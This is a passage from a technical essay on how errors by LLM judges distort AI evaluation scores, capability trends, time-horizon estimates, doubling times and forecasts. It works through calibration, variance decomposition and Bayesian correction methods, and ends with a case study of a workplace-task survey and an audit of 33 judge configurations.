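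The crowdworkers' ratings were not random. Each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so both panels would pass a consistency check. But the system that wrote a summary explained 18–34% of the variance in the experts' ratings and only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. If these 16 systems were successive AI models, only the experts' ratings could show progress.

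The data don't explain why the panels differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, so the rating procedure may matter as much as the expertise. Using a larger judge did not close the gap. From the smallest model tested to the largest, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

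### Prompts, temperatures and judge models

A judge's error rates belong to a particular configuration: a model, a prompt and a temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures how much these choices matter. Several judges score the same items under several prompt wordings and temperatures, with repeated runs of each combination. A regression then splits each score into parts:

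score = overall mean + item + prompt wording + temperature + judge model + two-way interactions + residual

An item–judge interaction means that judges disagree about particular items in ways that differences in their general strictness don't explain. Messing treats items, prompt wordings and repeated runs as samples from larger populations, and treats temperature and judge model as the researcher's choices.

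For N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and R runs at a fixed temperature, the variance of the average score is as follows, leaving out two interactions with temperature:

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(VM) + σ²(residual)/(NVMR)

Adding items shrinks every term with N in the denominator. The prompt term shrinks only if the researcher adds wordings, and the prompt–judge interaction shrinks only if the researcher adds wordings or judges. The formula leaves out the judge's general strictness, which shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless of the number of items, so Messing recommends reporting how the result changes with the judge.

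The largest source of variance differs between tasks. In one safety test, three judges decided whether 141 AI responses were safe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences between judges that varied from response to response (the item–judge interaction) accounted for 44% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Most responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed about a few borderline ones. Doubling the number of responses would cut the variance of the average score by 39%, and using one judge instead of three would roughly double it. These percentages depend on the statistical scale. In a logistic model, the interaction's share is 87%.

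General strictness mattered far more when judges compared pairs of AI-written political answers. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first answer in 5–15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22–34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55–71%. Messing excludes this task from the coverage tests because the average of three such different results is not a meaningful target.

For the other tasks, Messing built an ordinary 95% interval from each of 45 configurations and checked whether it contained the average over the configurations. MMLU is scored without a judge, so its variation came from the tested models' own prompts and settings.

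| Task | Coverage of ordinary intervals | Coverage with configuration variance included |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 80% | 93% |
| Political ratings from 1 to 5 | 49% | 93% |

The test probably understates the problem. Every configuration scored the same items as the average it was compared with, so the test excludes error from sampling items. The target is also an average over machine configurations rather than a human score, so even the wider intervals could miss the human score if all the judges shared a bias.

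Adding items can lower coverage, because the interval narrows around a score that is still off by the same amount. In a simulation by Messing, coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. The simulation used fairly large prompt, temperature and judge effects of similar size to make the mechanism visible, so coverage may fall less in real evaluations.

Some of this error cancels in a trend. If a prompt makes the judge equally strict towards every model, it shifts all the scores together and does not change the differences between them. The error does not cancel if a prompt or judge affects newer models' scores differently, for example by penalising longer answers. Messing's decomposition does not separate interactions between the graded model and the judge. To find them, an evaluator would have to regrade old and new models under several configurations and compare the gains.

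### What a small pilot recovers

Researchers can estimate the main sources of variance without running the full design. For the political answers, Messing compared a full run of 54,000 calls per scoring method, costing $75, with a $16 pilot of 4,050 calls. The pilot used 30 items, three wordings, three temperatures, three judges and five runs.

For both scoring methods, the pilot identified the same largest source of variance as the full run and led to the same advice about where to spend more. Its forecast of the full run's variance was within 6% for paired comparisons but about 25% too low for ratings from 1 to 5, because several small components were estimated as zero in the pilot. The pilot data were a subset of the full data, so a pilot on new items might do worse.

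An even smaller design, with 30 items, two wordings and three runs, takes 180 calls and costs less than $1. It can indicate which of the factors it varies contributes the most variance, but a pilot with a single judge can't detect disagreement between judges. When a factor has only about three levels, the 95% intervals cover the true value only 80–90% of the time. Messing corrects this by repeatedly simulating new data from the fitted model and refitting the model each time.

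A pilot makes the error bar more accurate but doesn't reduce the error. Reducing the error requires running several judge configurations in the main evaluation and averaging their results. On 50 AI answers about state institutions, single configurations matched the majority of nine human raters 76% of the time on average (range 66% to 84%). Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. Averaging can't remove mistakes that all the judges share.

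### Estimating graders and models together

The methods so far estimate the judge's errors first and then correct the scores. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose doing both at once with a Bayesian generalised linear model, a form of regression that can handle verdicts, grades or paired preferences. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The model uses all the human and machine grades together:

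hidden score = β0 + β1 × grader + β2 × AI model

Estimated cutpoints divide the hidden score into grades, for example from 1 to 10. With one person, one judge and two AI models, the grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, and the AI-model variable is +1 for one model and −1 for the other. The judge's leniency compared with the person is therefore 2β1, and the gap between the AI models is 2β2.

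The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that a Bayesian analysis returns a range of possible values with their probabilities instead of a single estimate. In practice, it produces thousands of sets of coefficients that fit the data and the prior assumptions. To estimate the score a person would have given, the analyst changes the grader to "person" and recalculates the score with each set. The more uncertain the judge's leniency is, the more these scores vary, so the final interval includes calibration uncertainty without a separate correction formula.

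The same approach extends to many graders. The model draws each person's strictness from one distribution and each judge's from another, so estimates for graders with few scores also use information from others of their type. The model can also show why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, but it rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. All their examples use simulated data, so they don't test how well the method works with real judges.

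The joint model also requires assumptions. Dubois and colleagues treat human scores as a form of ground truth, so errors in the reference labels remain. The simple version also assumes that the judge is equally lenient towards every AI model on the hidden scale. This differs from assuming constant sensitivity and specificity, and it can give a very different answer.

Of the 100 graded answers from the first section, people accepted 60 and the judge accepted 66. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the hidden scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The judge was too lenient by 0.26 on this scale. With the same error rates, the judge would accept 84% of a newer model's outputs if 90% were correct. Subtracting 0.26 from the log-odds of 84% gives a corrected score of 80%, ten points too low. The 95% interval, which accounts for uncertainty in the judge's leniency, runs from about 70% to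 88% and excludes the true score of 90%.

The judge's leniency changed because constant error rates make raw scores too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. A joint model can account for this by treating the correctness of each output as unknown and including the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does this with maximum likelihood.

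Dubois and colleagues also describe a version with a separate term for each combination of grader and AI model. If people have labelled some of the newer model's outputs, this term can estimate the judge's change from lenient to strict. Without those labels, the data contain no information about the change, and the result depends on the prior. Their prior allows a shift of about two log-odds units in either direction, enough to turn a score of 80% into 35% or 97%. An analyst could choose a narrower prior based on how much the judge's leniency varied among older, labelled models, but that assumes the newest model is no more unusual than they were.

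## How judge error passes into slopes, doubling times and forecasts

A judge with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gap between any two models to J times its true size. A line fitted to the raw scores therefore has J times the true slope, and an analyst can correct it by dividing by J.

The judge from the earlier worked example has a specificity of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.90 and 100 labels of each type. If it grades a series of models whose true scores rise from 30% to 75% over three years, or 15 points a year, the raw scores rise from 41% to 72.5%, or 10.5 points a year. Dividing that slope by 0.70 recovers the true rate of 15 points a year. These models and those in the calculations below are invented, and the figures come from the formulas.

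The estimate of J has a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05, about 7% of the estimate. The corrected slope has the same relative error, which gives a 95% interval from 13.2 to 17.4 points a year. Plotting more models doesn't narrow this interval, because every model's score depends on the same estimate of J.

A judge can only err upwards on an incorrect output and downwards on a correct one, so its errors are negatively correlated with the true value and flatten the line. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, explains that error in the outcome of a linear regression usually makes the slope less precise without biasing it. That well-known result doesn't apply here because it assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value.

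### One calibration or many

If people label each model's outputs separately, each corrected score has its own calibration error, and fitting a line through many scores averages these errors out. The table gives the slope's standard error from calibration alone, in points per year. It assumes evenly spaced releases over the three years and constant error rates.

| Models in the trend | One shared calibration, 200 labels in all | Separate calibrations, 200 labels per model | Shared calibration using all of those labels |
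|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Calibrating the judge separately for each model, with 200 labels per model, gives a more precise slope than a single set of 200 labels only once the trend has about 15 models. That takes 3,000 labels, and pooling them would give a still more precise slope. There is therefore no statistical reason to calibrate each model separately if the judge's error rates are constant across models, but there is a reason to do so if they may vary.

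Suppose the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35 over the three years while the analyst keeps using 0.20. The newest model's corrected score is then 80% instead of 75%, and the estimated slope is 16.8 points a year instead of 15. The error is modest only because the newest model gives few wrong answers that the judge could mark as correct. On a harder benchmark, where true scores rise from 10% to 25%, the same change in the false-positive rate produces an estimated slope of 10.4 points a year instead of 5.

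Changes in the error rates unrelated to release date are less harmful. They scatter the scores around the trend line, but average out over a longer series of models.

### Time horizons measured with a judge

METR scores most of its tasks with software, but anyone measuring time horizons for legal or scientific work would probably need a judge. METR's success curve is:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

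Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and, with logarithms to base 2, β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task length doubles. METR uses natural logarithms in its March 2026 note, so a β of 0.6 per doubling is 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87, in that note's units.

When a judge grades the attempts, the share it accepts is:

(1 − q0) + J·σ(β(log h − log t))

For the judge above, this curve starts near 90% on very short tasks and levels off at 20% on very long ones. It crosses a given level p where the true success rate is (p − (1 − q0))/J, so it crosses 50% where the true rate is 42.9% and 80% where the true rate is 85.7%. With β = 0.6, the judged 50% horizon is 1.39 times as long as the true one, and the judged 80% horizon is about 0.63 times as long.

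For a model with a true 50% horizon of two hours and a true 80% horizon of 24 minutes, this judge's scores raise the 50% estimate to 2 hours 47 minutes and lower the 80% estimate to 15 minutes. The model therefore looks more capable by one measure and less reliable by the other.

This also affects what researchers conclude from the shape of the curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), with β in natural-log units. A ratio of 0.25 or less is consistent with every task carrying a constant risk of failure per minute, with some tasks riskier than others. In the family of models Zhao studies, a higher ratio is possible only if the risk rises as a task goes on. If the true β is 1.2, the true ratio is 0.32, but the judge above would lower the estimate to 0.18, and the evidence for a rising risk would disappear.

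The judged curve has no horizon at success levels above the judge's sensitivity, q1. If q1 is below 0.80, the judge rejects more than a fifth of correct answers even on the easiest tasks, so the judged curve never reaches 80% and has no 80% horizon.

METR described the same problem in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with label noise far below 1%. If broken tasks or wrong labels held every model's success rate at 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

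A sensitivity just above the required level can still make the measured horizon too short. With a sensitivity of 0.995 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the judged 99% horizon is only about half the true one.

### Doubling times

If judge error multiplies every model's horizon by 1.39, the doubling time stays the same, because a constant factor moves every point on a logarithmic plot up by the same distance. Uncertainty about that factor doesn't affect the doubling time either, as long as all the models share one calibration. With 100 labels of each type, calibration leaves each corrected 50% horizon uncertain by a factor of about 1.41 either way, but when the calibration is shared, that error shifts all the horizons by the same factor.

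METR similarly argues that errors at the bottom of its own trend matter little, because the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

A time-horizon trend is safer in this respect than a trend in percentage scores, whose slope depends on J. But the cancellation occurs only if both β and the error rates are constant. The judge above adds 0.29/β doublings to a horizon, which is 0.48 at β = 0.6 and 0.72 at β = 0.4, so the same judge would lengthen newer models' horizons more if those models had shallower curves (lower β).

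*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian) offers some support for a common slope β on METR's data. On 11 of 12 measures, a fit with one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than a fit with separate slopes.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so success hardly falls across that range. If β is 0.2 in that range, the judge above would multiply a model's estimated horizon by 2.7. This error would affect models with horizons of a few minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and would distort the early part of the trend.

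Judge drift directly changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, and the judge starts with a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 0.90. False positives and false negatives then cancel at a true success rate of 50%, so the first model's judged horizon is correct. If the false-positive rate reaches 0.20 after 24 months, the newest model's judged horizon is 1.39 times its true horizon. The horizon then appears to have doubled 6.48 times instead of 6, which gives an estimated doubling time of 3.7 months.

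The table compares this case with changes in sensitivity, using only the first and last models.

| Change over 24 months | Doubling time of judged 50% horizon | Doubling time of judged 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| False-positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.85 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

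The 80% horizon is much more sensitive to changes in q1, because the 80% threshold is close to the ceiling that q1 sets. A five-point fall in q1 can make progress look a fifth slower.

Drift also distorts the doubling time more when progress is slow, because the rise in the false-positive rate adds the same 0.48 doublings whatever the true trend. If the true doubling time is seven months, the judged doubling time is 6.1 months, an error of 12% instead of 7%.

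The judge can produce this error even if it doesn't change over time. Suppose it misses more mistakes in long work, with a false-positive rate of 0.10 on short tasks and 0.20 on tasks 64 times as long. As models improve, their horizons move into the range where the false-positive rate is higher, and the estimated doubling time is again about 3.7 months. To catch this, evaluators need to calibrate on long tasks as well as on new models, but long outputs are the most expensive for people to label.

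### Fitting the usual curve to judged data

The calculations above take the horizon as the task length at which the judged curve crosses 50%. An analyst who follows METR's method would instead fit a two-parameter logistic curve, which has to run from 100% down to 0%. Data from this judge run only from 90% down to 20%, so the fitted curve is too shallow, and where it crosses 50% depends on which task lengths the benchmark includes.

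This example uses a benchmark of twelve tasks, each twice as long as the last, from about one minute to 32 hours. Every model has β = 0.6, the same judge scores all attempts, and there are enough attempts to remove sampling error. A maximum-likelihood fit gives the following horizons.

| True 50% horizon | Judged curve crosses 50% at | Fitted 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
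| 7.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 14 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 24 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 16 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours | 3.2 hours | 52 minutes |

The fitted 50% horizon is 1.9 times too long for the weakest model, 1.6 times for the middle one and 2.7 times for the strongest. The weakest model fails most of the tasks, and the judge's false acceptances on long tasks raise its curve at that end. The strongest model passes most of the tasks, and the judge's false rejections on short tasks flatten its curve, because very few longer tasks constrain the fit at the other end.

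The factor now varies, so it no longer cancels. If the true horizon doubles every four months, the fitted horizons give a doubling time of 4.3 months between the first two models and 3.1 months between the last two. The plot shows a sharp acceleration even though progress was steady and the judge never changed.

Real failures on easy tasks can distort the curve in the same way, as METR found with recent models. The same problem occurs in perception experiments, where human observers sometimes blink or press the wrong button. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give an example with six blocks of about 50 trials. One miss in the easiest block lowers the score there from 100% to 98% and cuts the slope of a two-parameter fit from 1.05 to 0.56. When Wichmann and Hill let the top of the curve vary between 94% and 100%, the slope returned to 1.06.

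Their general formula has the same form as the judged curve, with a lower limit for guesses and an upper limit for lapses. Fitting these limits to the data may not remove all the bias, though. They found that fitting the upper limit gives nearly unbiased results. Prins tried to reproduce this in 2012 and instead found systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes, which were worst when an adaptive procedure chose how hard each trial would be.

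AI benchmarks have a similar weakness because designers concentrate on tasks near the edge of what models can do. METR, for example, mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might solve within one or two years. Such tasks provide little information about the top of the curve. If an analyst has labels, it is safer to set the curve's limits from the judge's estimated error rates than to estimate them by fitting the curve.

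### Carrying the error through by simulation

The formulas so far treat one source of error at a time. A simulation can combine calibration uncertainty with the choice of tasks and the randomness of attempts:

1. Draw one specificity and one sensitivity for each calibration. With 80 correct rejections out of 100, the specificity comes from a Beta(81, 21) distribution. With 90 correct acceptances out of 100, the sensitivity comes from a Beta(91, 11) distribution. All models that share a calibration get the same pair of values.
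2. Redraw families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.
3. Correct every score with the drawn error rates. For time horizons, refit each success curve with its floor at 1 − q0 and its ceiling at q1.
4. Fit the trend through the results, and store the slope or doubling time and the forecast.
5. Repeat several thousand times, and report the middle 95% of each stored quantity.

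When models share a calibration, the easiest mistake is to draw new error rates for each model in step 1. The simulation then treats one shared error as many independent ones and averages it out. For the 40-model trend in percentage scores, the standard error would be 0.7 points a year instead of 1.1. For time horizons, the same mistake overstates the uncertainty in the doubling time, which shared calibration error doesn't affect.

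To estimate a trend, step 2 should use the same redrawn tasks for every model, so that an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. METR redraws the tasks separately for each model, which suits an error bar on a single model's horizon.

Resampling only the attempts would miss most of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, meaning all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous. A judge will probably also repeat its mistakes on similar attempts at the same task, so a calibration sample should cover many tasks rather than many attempts at a few.

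Health researchers call this general approach quantitative bias analysis. According to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, the observed data alone cannot supply the error parameters, so researchers must specify values or distributions for them, usually from validation studies. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* allows the validation study to use other patients, provided they are exchangeable with those in the analysis. For an AI trend, that condition means assuming that the judge treats old and new models alike.

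An analyst who doubts the assumption can add drift to step 1 by drawing a change in the error rates as well as their starting values. Suppose the change in the false-positive rate over 24 months has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the true doubling time is four months, this drift alone gives a 95% range of about 3.7 to 4.4 months. The standard deviation is a judgement, and readers can't assess the resulting interval unless the analyst states the figure used.

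Some draws will produce negative corrected scores for weak early models. Setting these scores to zero raises the early end of the line and flattens the trend. To avoid this, the analyst can keep the negative scores when fitting the line or use a method that never produces them.

### Putting the error rates into the likelihood

One such method builds the judge's mistakes into the curve and fits everything at once. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, developed it for economic data with wrongly recorded yes-or-no answers. Their equation for the probability of a recorded "yes" is:

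a0 + (1 − a0 − a1)·F

F is the usual curve, a0 is the chance that a true "no" appears as "yes", and a1 is the chance of the reverse. For an LLM judge, a0 = 1 − q0, a1 = 1 − q1 and the multiplier is J, so the formula gives the judged success curve.

If a0 + a1 is below 1, so that J is positive, maximum likelihood gives consistent estimates, meaning that they approach the true values as the data grow. Estimates from an ordinary logistic regression don't. In simulations by Hausman and colleagues, misclassifying as little as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias, so even a judge that people would call excellent can distort an ordinary fit.

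The method can also estimate a0 and a1 without any labels. Hausman and Morton (1994), in *Misclassification of a Dependent Variable in a Discrete Response Setting*, applied an earlier version to survey data on whether people had changed jobs. They found significant misclassification, and recorded job changes were far more likely to be wrong than recorded stays. If the same approach worked for judges, calibration would not require labeled data.

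Information about the judge's error rates has to come from the ends of the curve. Tasks that every model fails show how often the judge accepts bad work, and tasks that every model passes show how often it rejects good work. Benchmarks rarely cover both ends for the newest models. METR's longest tasks take under 30 hours, but a model with a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.6 would still succeed on 31% of 30-hour tasks, so the floor of its curve lies well beyond the longest tasks in the data.

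*On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (2021) derives exact conditions under which data with misclassified outcomes determine both the error rates and the regression coefficients. It also provides a test for the case in which the data no longer determine them if a coefficient is zero. For example, if success didn't depend on task length, a judge would accept every task at the same rate, and that one rate wouldn't be enough to determine the success rate and the judge's two error rates.

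A fitted ceiling also combines the model's failures on easy tasks with the judge's errors. Suppose the model fails 5% of even the easiest tasks and the judge has the usual error rates. The judged curve then levels off at 86.5% instead of 90%, and the fit treats the whole shortfall from 100% as judge error. As a result, the estimated 50% horizon is 13% too high and the 80% horizon is 39% too high. Only labels on easy tasks can separate the two sources of error.

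Researchers in many fields commonly use validation data to correct for misclassified outcomes, as *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) notes. With a calibration sample, the analyst multiplies the likelihood of the judge's verdicts by the likelihood of the calibration counts and maximises the product. The interval for the slope then accounts for calibration uncertainty, and the estimated success rates always lie between 0 and 1.

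The bigger risk is that the error rates depend on the variables in the regression. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) compared survey answers about food stamps with government records. When misreporting was related to people's characteristics, estimators that assumed it wasn't made the bias worse in every case the paper examined. Estimators that allowed for the relationship did well with validation data or an accurate model of the misreporting.

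The variables in a capability trend are release date and task length, and a judge's error rates could plausibly depend on both. If they do, a correction that assumes constant error rates could give a worse slope than no correction.

### A full Bayesian model

A Bayesian model can include the calibration sample, the success curves and the trend together. One version for time horizons has three parts:

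- The number of attempts the judge accepts on each task follows a binomial distribution whose probability is the judged success curve.
- The logarithm of each model's horizon equals a straight line in release date plus a deviation for that model.
- The calibration counts follow binomial distributions with probabilities q0 and q1.

The interval for the slope then reflects all three sources of uncertainty.

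The simulation in the previous steps draws error rates from the calibration sample alone. The Bayesian model also uses the graded attempts to estimate them. If a weak AI model's raw score is 22%, for example, false-positive rates well above 22% become unlikely. This helps when the success curve has the right shape, but otherwise the Bayesian model may adjust the judge's error rates to compensate, so it's worth checking whether the fitted rates still agree with the calibration labels.

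*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) shows how much uncertainty about a test's error rates can matter. An early study of Covid-19 antibodies tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, and 50 were positive. After adjusting for demographics, the study reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. The test had correctly identified 399 of 401 known negative samples and 103 of 122 known positive samples.

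Gelman and Carpenter put all these counts into one model and obtained a 95% interval from 0 to 1.8%. With two false positives among 401 samples, most of the 50 positive results could have been errors, so the data did not support the original study's main conclusion. The first models in an AI trend often have similarly low scores, and those scores affect the slope.

A later version of the study had 13 sets of data on specificity and three on sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates vary between sets and modelled that variation with a distribution. An analyst can do the same with labelled AI models, giving each model its own set of judge error rates. Setting the variation to zero gives shared calibration, and allowing unlimited variation gives separate calibration. With values in between, the analyst can use data from older models to help estimate the judge's error rates on a new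 one, without assuming that the rates are identical.

The variation is hard to estimate from a few sets of data. With weak prior assumptions, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. Three sets of data could not rule out a very low sensitivity in the new study. A stronger prior, which assumed that sensitivity varied only moderately, narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

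The same problem would arise if only three of the models in a trend had labels, and the prior would largely determine the trend's error bar. Gelman and Carpenter argue that other methods also depend on such assumptions, even when the assumptions are unstated. The assumption of no variation at all is also a strong one.

### How the error grows in a forecast

An error in the slope affects a forecast more the further the forecast extends beyond the newest model. The next table shows this for ten models over 24 months, with 50% horizons that double every four months. The first two columns of factors give the 95% range, in either direction, from calibration uncertainty for the judge in the worked example. The last column gives the overestimate when the false-positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20 over the 24 months and the analyst misses the change.

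| Months after the newest model | Shared calibration, constant error rates | Separate calibration of each model | Unnoticed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.65 |
| 24 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| 48 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.71 |

If all models share one calibration and the judge's error rates stay constant, the forecast is no more uncertain than the estimate of today's horizon, because calibration error shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Calibrating separately gives a more precise forecast at first, because the errors average out, but the remaining error in the slope makes it less precise after about a year. Separate calibration does protect against drift in the error rates, which would otherwise bias the forecast by a growing amount that the error bars don't include.

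These factors are moderate compared with the uncertainty from the tasks themselves. METR's usual error bars are about a factor of two either way. Adding an independent calibration error of a factor of 1.41 would widen them to a factor of about 2.2 for a single model. An undetected drift could matter more in a long forecast.

The same drift shifts forecast dates more when progress is slower. Suppose the newest model has a true horizon of 16 hours and an analyst wants to forecast when models will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of work. If the true doubling time is four months, they will reach it in 13.5 months. With the unnoticed drift, the analyst starts from 22 hours, uses a doubling time of 3.7 months and forecasts 10.8 months, which is 2.7 months too early. If the true doubling time is seven months, the forecast is 17.8 months instead of 23.7, almost six months too early.

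For the percentage scores at the start, the true line reaches 90% one year after the newest model. Shared calibration error alone gives that date an interval of about ±6 months. The date when models passed 50% has nearly as wide an interval, so extending a straight line adds little uncertainty as long as the error rates stay constant.

Analysts often fit percentage scores with an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, which eventually passes 100%. They then extend the log-odds of the scores, which makes errors near the judge's ceiling much larger. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a raw score of 85% corrects to 92.9%. If the sensitivity is one standard error lower, at 0.87, the score corrects to 97.0%, and if it is one standard error higher, at 0.93, the score corrects to 89.0%. The log-odds of these three corrected scores are 2.6, 3.5 and 2.1. The newest model has a large influence on the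 slope, so a small error in sensitivity can change the whole forecast.

Forecasts that assume accelerating progress are even more sensitive to judge error. METR notes that a prominent forecasting model from the AI Futures Project depends heavily on how quickly the growth of time horizons speeds up. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. In the twelve-task example, a constant judge and a two-parameter fit made steady progress look like acceleration, with the doubling time falling from 4.3 months to 3.1. Anyone who estimates acceleration from judged tasks would need to rule out this effect before extending the curve.

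## A worked case: the share of workplace tasks AI can do

The last section's calculations used invented models. For workplace tasks, there is a real trend based on human ratings, and an audit compares LLM judges with workers on responses from the same project. Together, they can be used to compare the size of judge error with a year of measured progress.

### A trend from human ratings

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the working time, and GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of them. One five-minute example is to write three restaurant bills with the right sales taxes, and a week-long one is to design a nine-month programme to train future managers. Each example was answered by five language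 models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025.

A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated all five responses, without knowing that AI had written them. The rating, from 1 to 9, describes how a manager would see the response:

- 1 to 3: it needs substantial or complete rework.
- 4 to 6: it is useful after edits.
- 7: it is minimally sufficient without edits.
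- 8: it matches the work of an average worker.
- 9: it is better than that.

A score of 7 or more counts as success. The July 2026 version of the paper has 60,845 ratings, and 60% of them are successes.

To estimate the trend, Mertens and colleagues took the 31,596 ratings of frontier models, meaning the best ones available in each quarter, and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log10(human minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

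For a task that takes a person 1.5 hours, this gives a success rate of about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and 71% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks that take from 5 minutes to 24 hours, success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. Extending the trend gives success rates of 88–97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because it assumes AI progress continues at its recent pace.

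The same equation gives a doubling time for task length. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308 × 0.301 = 0.093, and newer models make up that loss in 0.093/0.411 years, or 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the yearly gain in success rates. When success rates hardly fall with task length, a tiny improvement greatly increases the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate, so a short doubling time can go with very little extra automation.

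The paper's revisions support that choice. In the first version, Mertens and colleagues used about 17,000 ratings and estimated a yearly gain of 8 to 11 points, almost the same as their later estimate. But they estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months, 40% longer than the July estimate.

A time horizon on these tasks would also be very sensitive to judge error. In the earlier worked example, the judge's errors multiplied the 50% horizon by 1.39 at a β of 0.6 per doubling. At a β of 0.093, the same errors would multiply it by 8.6.

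### What the intervals cover

No LLM judge graded these responses, so the 90% intervals have no calibration term. The standard errors are clustered by participant, since one person's five ratings tend to be high or low together, whether because the person is lenient or because the example is easy.

The band around the projection uses only the standard error of the release-date coefficient, which is 0.020. For a 1.5-hour task, the equation gives 94% at the start of 2030, and a band computed this way runs from about 93% to 95%. It doesn't account for progress speeding up or slowing down, or for uncertainty about the shape of the curve, though Mertens and colleagues tried one other curve and got similar projections.

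The intervals also treat ratings of the same AI model as independent unless the same person gave them. But the 31,596 ratings cover only 20 frontier models, and some models will be better or worse than the trend line predicts for their release date. More ratings of the same 20 models would narrow the intervals without making it clearer how far the next model will fall from the trend line.

Human graders make mistakes too, and these may have lowered the slope in the survey. Mertens and colleagues included people who failed one of four attention checks but excluded those who failed more. In a regression on all 41 models, the release-date coefficient was 0.414 for people who passed every check and 0.336 for those who failed one. The second figure is a fifth lower, a gap of about three standard errors. Careless grading would flatten the trend this way, as an imperfect judge does, but the two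 groups may also have rated different kinds of task. If carelessness is the cause, the published trend is probably somewhat too shallow.

### Thirty-three judges on the same responses

Harry Lyu and Neil Thompson, who both worked on the survey, then tested whether LLM judges could stand in for the workers. For their October 2026 audit, they built a data set, O*NET-BENCH, from 45,796 of the project's ratings. They kept 4,501 of these for testing, which shared no tasks or workers with the rest.

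They compared 33 judge configurations, each a combination of a model, a prompt and settings. Some judges scored one response at a time, and others saw all the responses to a task together. Some prompts included examples with the workers' ratings. A few judges were versions of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on 36,649 of the ratings.

The audit uses pair accuracy to measure how well a judge orders responses. For every two responses to the same task that the worker rated differently, a judge gets one point for ranking them in the same order as the worker, half a point for a tie and nothing for the opposite order. Guessing gives 0.50. All 33 configurations scored higher, with a median of 0.631. The best score among those that graded nearly the whole test set was 0.658.

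This signal is real but shallow, since a regression on word frequencies, fitted to the same 36,649 ratings, reached 0.643 without a language model.

The judges differed far more in how many responses they accepted.

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Mean score minus workers' mean | Share scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, responses together, with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
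| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
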